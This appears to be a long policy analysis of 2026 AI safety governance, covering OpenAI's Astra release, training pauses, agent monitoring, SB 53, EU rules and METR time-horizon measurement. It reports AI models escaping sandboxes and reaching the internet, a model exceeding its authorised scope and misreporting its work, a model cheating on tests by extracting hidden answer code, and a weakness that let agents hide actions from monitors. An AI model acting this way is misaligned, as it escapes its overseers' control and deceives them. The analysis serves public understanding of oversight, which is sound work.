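OpenAI also introduced the safeguards later than it had promised in version 2. It had said it would start on them when a model looked likely to cross a threshold, but it required monitoring of all of Astra's tool use only after the 7 August finding. Astra may therefore have done some of its earlier work unmonitored when it already had the abilities that worried the testers.

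OpenAI expected from the start to release Astra eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

### The August training pause and the cost of monitoring

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The two-week pause seems to have ended by then, since OpenAI described it in the past tense and later said it happened in the aftermath of the July attack. The public learned of the pause too late to monitor whether OpenAI kept to it.

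Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. A significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

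Version 2 does not prescribe a two-week pause, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise. The company cited both the attack and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the Critical threshold caused.

The new monitoring uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects on-call staff to pause the job if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI therefore chooses caution when in doubt, as Anthropic did when it added its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and a pause is much less disruptive because it affects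 only one job.

OpenAI said this monitoring requires additional computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitors. Inference is running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it for the model's attempts at tasks. The Next Web called the figure "a fifth of the machine", which is too high unless OpenAI monitors everything the machine does. Suppose a training run spends 70 units of computing on attempts and 30 on adjusting the model's weights. Monitoring every attempt would add 14 units (20 per cent of 70), so the run would use 14 per cent more computing. OpenAI cautioned that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. It also reported great cost and delays from its other security work, but gave no figures.

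In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. As recently as May, in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Now it wanted something broader that also covered the environments in which it trains and uses models, and it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the decision to models now approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly drawn up in 2023.

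The changes OpenAI described in August made its safety practice stricter, but it published no new text before launching Astra. OpenAI approved Astra under the old framework plus newer requirements that the public knew only from blog posts. When a company rewrites its safety rules while a model is waiting for approval, people may suspect it of lowering the standard, as Anthropic arguably did with its security footnote in May 2025.

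There was also a dispute about who would apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The Next Web's article on the rewrite presents the disbanding as fact, but the public evidence does not establish it.

### The restart and the Critical rating

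OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, and it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It disclosed the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also rated Astra Critical.

The restart complied with version 2 if OpenAI had specified its Critical-level safeguards by 28 August. The closest thing to a public Critical standard is the description of these safeguards in the September post, which OpenAI published four days after restarting the run it should have governed. According to the post, the safeguards must stop malicious people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and must detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without anyone asking. The second requirement applies during development as well as after release.

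The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

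The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few targets, so a company trying to avoid the rating could have argued that the threshold had not been met. OpenAI accepted the rating, but by then this had few consequences for the company, because the same post declared the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI did not face the choice that Karnofsky had feared at Anthropic, where a finding of danger could have meant stopping for years.

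Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests with jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Separate filters and account checks provide further protection. OpenAI did not say in the post what refusal rate it required. Under the beta framework, it would have had to rate Astra medium or lower with safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI would still have made that judgement itself, but on a scale with published descriptions.

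OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July attack and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal to allow an action. These are large improvements, but a test modelled on the last accident may not reveal other ways a model could cause one.

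On 1 September OpenAI's testers were still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards. The rollout began two days later, and Astra became the first model OpenAI had released with a Critical cyber rating (Fortune, 2026). A small group of testers received the advanced cyber functions first, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt other users' harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security.

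OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. Two days before the launch, it still declined to give a date. Without an original date, outsiders cannot measure how late Astra was.

### The September pause

About three weeks after the restart, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). This condition does not specify a test or an outside judge.

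Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, which they used to escape their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It concluded that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker conclusion than that there was no route at all.

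The pause was clearly useful because it exposed real holes. Those holes also count against the August requirements, which were supposed to prevent any single compromised component from opening a way to the internet. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to implement the requirements, so the September failure may have occurred in a part of the system where they were not yet in place. Either way, OpenAI judged its environment safe enough for its largest run on 28 August and had to stop again in September.

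OpenAI disclosed the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had reported several weaknesses found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own statement that it met its condition for resuming.

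### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and getting it to persist with difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, so the fault was closely tied to an improvement customers would have paid for.

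OpenAI had already mentioned both qualities in public. On 18 August it said it was training models to be more honest about their actions, and on 1 September it reported tests of whether Astra stayed within its authorised scope. But neither the framework nor those posts set a score a model had to reach before launch. The framework's thresholds cover what a model can do in three dangerous fields, not its candour with users. Jain's statement, as quoted in the press, gave no results, so outsiders do not know how far the model fell short.

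OpenAI enforced a release gate at the expense of a launch date. It withheld a new flagship model a few weeks before it was due and announced this the day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want something new to show. The Associated Press reported that the concerns came from the company's own researchers. In 2024, OpenAI had instead compressed GPT-4o's tests to fit the launch date. On 18 November, after the planned launch month had passed, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back.

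However, nobody could have predicted the decision from the published rules. If OpenAI had launched the model, a critic would have struggled to name a condition it had broken. The best candidate is the requirement, described on 1 September, to contain unauthorised actions by models with Critical cyber abilities. Jain did not cite this requirement in the reported statement, and OpenAI could have answered that its monitoring would catch such actions.

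Circumstances may have made the decision easier, if no written rule forced it. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day. Another incident involving a newly released model would have been especially damaging. With training paused, OpenAI also could not have corrected the behaviour through more reinforcement learning before October. It still had new products to sell, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a sibling model released at about the same time. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of its safety publications, shows a system card for a third sibling, GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October. Under less scrutiny and with no sibling model ready, OpenAI might have decided differently on the same test results.

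There is a reasonable case for leaving room for judgement. The long-running model that OpenAI restricted before its July post had failed in ways that no existing test covered, so a list of pass marks fixed in the spring would have missed those failures. But OpenAI could have kept its discretion and still published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores when it held the model back. The scores would then have served as a rough baseline, and OpenAI would have had to explain itself if it later released a model that scored no better.

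The hold is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's leaders will give up a major launch for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence that commitments made in advance constrain releases, because the public learned of the standard only when OpenAI announced that a model had not met it.

### Safety cases and the missing framework

On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued for stricter rules requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI but doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level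 of capability brings previously unseen behaviour.

Like Anthropic's affirmative case, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a hurried or inconclusive test counts against going ahead. Anthropic had moved away from this approach in February, when it turned its own duty to make such a case into a recommendation to the industry.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some quite specific guidelines from OpenAI. Under them, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress. They should keep unalterable records of what agents do and monitor runs live with a system that can pause them automatically. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. The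 guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release, so they would not have determined whether GPT-6.1 Astra could launch.

By 18 November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company now considered it responsible to train frontier models only if they had no live internet access. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, whereas version 2 has the group review every covered model. This could be loose wording or a smaller role for the group. It is also unclear whether a training run has had to wait for a safety case. The press reports on the October restart describe only tests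 and repairs.

OpenAI seems not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by the start of December, 15 weeks after it announced the rewrite. Its list of safety publications shows none between 7 October and 9 November. In that period it updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. A slow rewrite is not a failing in itself, since Karnofsky needed a year to change Anthropic's policy. But the April 2025 framework is still formally in force, and anyone who wants to know the current standard has to piece it together from separate posts, any of which OpenAI can supersede with another post.

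Hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November on Anthropic's delayed training run, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that would apply to every developer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, describes two principles. Common standards would limit how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability level. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor how the model operates.

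Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. They cited OpenAI's pause as a decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make without knowing whether other labs held themselves to comparable standards. Version 2's clause on rival releases addresses the same problem, but OpenAI did not invoke the clause when announcing Astra's safeguards.

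OpenAI wants to base the capability levels mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers can measure it during pretraining, so a gate based on it could come much earlier than one that requires a nearly finished model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between labs and do not reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Models develop much of that skill through reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI had to pause twice in 2026. OpenAI published its own models' values, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part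 governments would play.

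## Laws that hold a company to its own published rules

Altman and Brockman did not settle who would enforce their proposed limits. A California law in force since January 2026 provides a narrower kind of enforcement. It lets each large developer write its own safety framework and penalises any that fails to follow it.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

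SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and reviews all this when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not fix any threshold, specify adequate safeguards or set a minimum testing period, so a company can limit its obligations by committing to less in its framework.

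A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This somewhat discourages companies from loosening a rule before a launch. However, because the 30 days run from the change, a company could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. A prosecutor might argue that the old text still applied on 2 March, and the statute doesn't settle whether it did.

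The rule on launch documents is stricter. A large developer must publish, before or at release, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took to follow its framework. The statute has no exception for releases labelled experimental, so Google could not lawfully wait three weeks after a release to publish this information, as it did with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours. The fine alone will not stop a launch worth tens of millions of dollars, although a public finding that the company broke the law might cost it more than the fine.

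Protecting employees may matter more than the fines, since staff revealed OpenAI's shortened tests. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions do not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, but they give officials a way to learn of breaches that published documents would not reveal.

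### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, largely follows California's model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She also announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with the 15 days California generally allows. The bill that legislators passed in June would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators dropped that ban from the final text.

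The European Union's rules come closer to a release gate. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these providers a recognised way to show compliance. METR (2025) drafted a model framework for companies to adapt to the Code.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Before going ahead with development or release, the company must decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

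OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its compliance document for both California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The upper two cyber tiers closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI also records why it accepts a risk and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning.

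The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, which the Code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025. The law made OpenAI address the subject again, though the company still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

OpenAI's document contains no estimates of when the company will reach the higher tiers. It is a public summary, so the estimates may be in the version OpenAI gives to regulators. If companies published such estimates, outsiders could see years ahead when a company expected a threshold to matter, and could later check whether it moved the threshold as the date approached.

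The company still makes the acceptance decision, but the European Commission can demand information, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

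The first public test of whether SB 53 could hold a company to its framework came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

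The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating also required safeguards against a misaligned model, and that OpenAI had not met this requirement. OpenAI answered that the requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

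The disagreement is about the phrase "in conjunction with" and its position in the framework. The entry for High cyber capability has three columns.

| Column | What it contains for High cyber capability | Does it mention long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Automating attacks, or finding and exploiting useful weaknesses | No |
| Associated risk | More attacks by outsiders; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets past OpenAI's own controls | Yes |
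| Safeguard guidelines | Security controls, protection against misuse, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | No |

On the critics' reading, crossing the threshold in the first column triggers everything in the third, and the second column only explains why. This reading is more natural because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards for any model that crosses a High threshold, and because rules with thresholds normally work this way.

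OpenAI's reading also has some support. The third column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", which suggests that a safeguard applies only where its matching risk exists. Another table in the framework lists long-range autonomy as a research topic, with a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the question affected any model, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers these safeguards, so at least one careful reader was already unsure.

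Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether a phrase in the second column limits the third. If OpenAI is right, the safeguards were not yet due. If the critics are right, OpenAI's system card makes it hard to argue that the company complied, because OpenAI was reviewing its internal use of the model only after the fact and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

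OpenAI also had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but its evidence for this was weaker, because it admitted that it had no robust tests for the ability and relied on substitutes. According to the system card, a US government testing centre also saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That does not prove autonomy in the framework's sense, since people had set the tasks. But OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently, applying safeguards for cyber capability because it could not rule out High, while leaving them out for autonomy because it lacked evidence of that ability.

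OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed, saying the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release either way. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to do so by amending its framework and publishing a justification. Instead, OpenAI announced its interpretation in the same document that announced the model, much as Anthropic had settled the meaning of its security standard just before launching Claude Opus 4. Ten months later, OpenAI still seems not to have published the promised revision.

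The argument returned in July, when OpenAI models operated independently for days while breaking into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of Midas asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The later models show how quickly an exemption based on a missing ability can stop applying, though they do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

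### What the authorities did

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No authority appears to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, so no court has decided which reading is right.

The attack on Hugging Face drew a much stronger response. A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served a subpoena that also covered other cyber incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate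 safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges a public nuisance and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. These general laws could apply to a company with no safety framework. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and says it has strengthened its controls.

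SB 53 seems to have been of little use here. The July incident fell outside its rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The statute's definition of a reportable incident helps to explain why. One type requires a model to use deception against its developer, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The other types require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the first type more loosely, as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, which sounds like what happened in July. But KQED describes models that exploited an unknown software flaw and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, which is a serious breach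 but not obviously deception.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, though it had opposed an earlier version. It made the proposal after an incident that exposed the gap and harmed OpenAI itself.

### A document for the law and a document for ambition

In February Nolan described the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California, but in July she described the same framework as voluntary. Both descriptions could seem right because SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI now designates a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as that framework.

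OpenAI says it keeps both documents because the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires, use different definitions and change as the science develops. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single document would have to serve regulators in two jurisdictions as well as the company's own researchers.

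The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document it enforces. Suppose one company pledges to halt development when a model reaches a certain capability level, while another pledges to apply "appropriate" safeguards. Both companies' models reach that level, and both companies keep training. The first has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second has a good chance of showing that it complied. Companies can still make ambitious promises without risking this penalty if they make them outside the framework.

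OpenAI's compliance document copies much of the description of Critical cyber capability but leaves out the duty to halt development. It also omits the specific requirement for misalignment safeguards at High capability, the rule behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on releases, and a prosecutor could argue that this makes part of the framework enforceable. That argument might fail, because the reference covers only one appendix.

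Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that Anthropic has shown it will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He worries that a company that wanted to could easily game any required risk report.

The promises in the voluntary documents still have some legal force, because SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore face a penalty, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But a company can openly abandon the policy without making a false statement, so the law does not require companies to keep most of their ambitious commitments.

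### Who else could hold a gate

Someone other than the developer could decide whether a model meets its release conditions. Embedded evaluators, like those now working inside Anthropic, come closest to this in practice, and OpenAI has also committed to having them. They can see a problem in time to act on it, whereas an outsider reading a system card learns of it on launch day. But this does not give them authority to stop a release, and they depend on the company for their access.

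The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies a similar idea across the industry, but it is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. A company that launched a model over its auditor's objections might suffer politically, but it would not have broken a law.

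In November Amodei proposed legislation that would go much further. He lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the overall pace of frontier development. Officials could block the training or release of a model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in capability research, compared with the 14 days Anthropic waits voluntarily. A lab that finishes a frontier model every 100 days would be unable to use its newest model in that research for 60 to 90 per cent of the time.

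In all the AI cases so far, the company that wants to launch also decides whether it may. A blocking power would fix that weakness. It would also stop a company from interpreting an ambiguous rule in its own favour, as OpenAI did in February. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz supports both points but asks who would judge the risk assessments and whether the audits would have any practical effect.

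### Objections to official gates

Regulators may lack the knowledge to use such a power well. They would have to judge evidence that even the developers find ambiguous, and a mistaken refusal could keep a useful model off the market for months. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year, a sign that legislators expected them to go out of date.

The testing of GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that governments can at least find problems in a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards by hand. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute found a single-message jailbreak that worked on 78 per cent of a set of prohibited requests when testers allowed up to 200 attempts. OpenAI's own hired testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over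 these findings, partly because it had other layers of protection. The government experts had the skill to test the model but no authority to stop its release. They also had no standard for how many jailbreaks are too many, and writing one would be harder than testing the model.

Strict rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that rivals might struggle with the costs of the stronger requirements OpenAI proposed for California. That is a reason to be wary when a market leader asks for regulation. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 does, but SB 53 measures size by revenue. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could therefore train a frontier model without having to publish a framework. A rule based on the model's capabilities would cover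 that start-up, but it would also cover some companies less able to pay for compliance.

One objection is that a gate in one country only helps developers elsewhere. Amodei opposes a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he argues that the American lead leaves room for caution and that export controls on chips can help preserve it. He estimates the lead over China at six to twelve months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of it if progress were delayed by the full wait. The loss should be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but several waits in a row could add up. The case for a long wait is therefore much stronger if China slows down too, or if the export controls work.

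Federal politics may decide whether AI companies are legally bound by their own published rules. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove California's requirement that companies follow their frameworks, or create a stronger one.

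## How uncertain the measurements and forecast dates are

Even a legally binding release rule has no effect until someone determines whether a model meets its condition. A company that plans around a capability threshold has to estimate whether its current model has crossed it, when a later model will, and how long the safeguards will take to build. Better tests can make the first estimate more accurate, but they are little help in predicting delays in building the safeguards.

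### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, now the best-known measure of how much work an AI model can do on its own. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

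METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them doing each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR runs the model six times on each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff check the results for cheating, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

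Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and METR fits α and β to the data. When *p* is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β).

The 50 per cent success threshold is a convention, and a different choice can give a very different horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. On the curve behind these figures, each doubling of a task's length divides the model's odds of success by about 1.5. If the curve holds for longer tasks, the model has about a one-in-three chance of completing a 16-hour task. That may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again,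 but a lab that wants to hand its research over to a model needs a success rate well above 50 per cent.

An even chance of success at a given task length is also an average across tasks, some of which the model always passes or always fails. METR earlier estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a model got the same result on every run of a task 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. Running the same tasks again therefore adds little information, and a more precise estimate needs more tasks.

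METR has few long tasks. The tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the longest in the current set of 228 take about 30 hours. METR had no valid human timings for 29 per cent of the 228, so it used an expert's figure for those. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few failures remain to show the limit of its ability. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy", as quoted in Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

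METR has begun to address the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives results from a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of these would take people far longer than any in the old set, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should help, but the times people would need for them are estimates, so some of the uncertainty moves from the models' results to the time scale used to express them.

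Some critics doubt that the scale means much. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes that its tasks are tidier than real work and that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired lacked the background of someone who does the job every day. A lab can avoid the problem of what the tasks represent by defining its gate as a score on them. The gate would then be clear, but it might have little to do with the danger.

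### A gate at 16 hours

Suppose a lab had promised in 2025 not to release any model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours or more until a certain safeguard was ready. In June 2026 it has a model with the same test results as GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated before release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts to cheat.

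| How METR scores cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance that the model is past 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 26 to 30% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 80 to 96% |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given | far past it on the point estimate |

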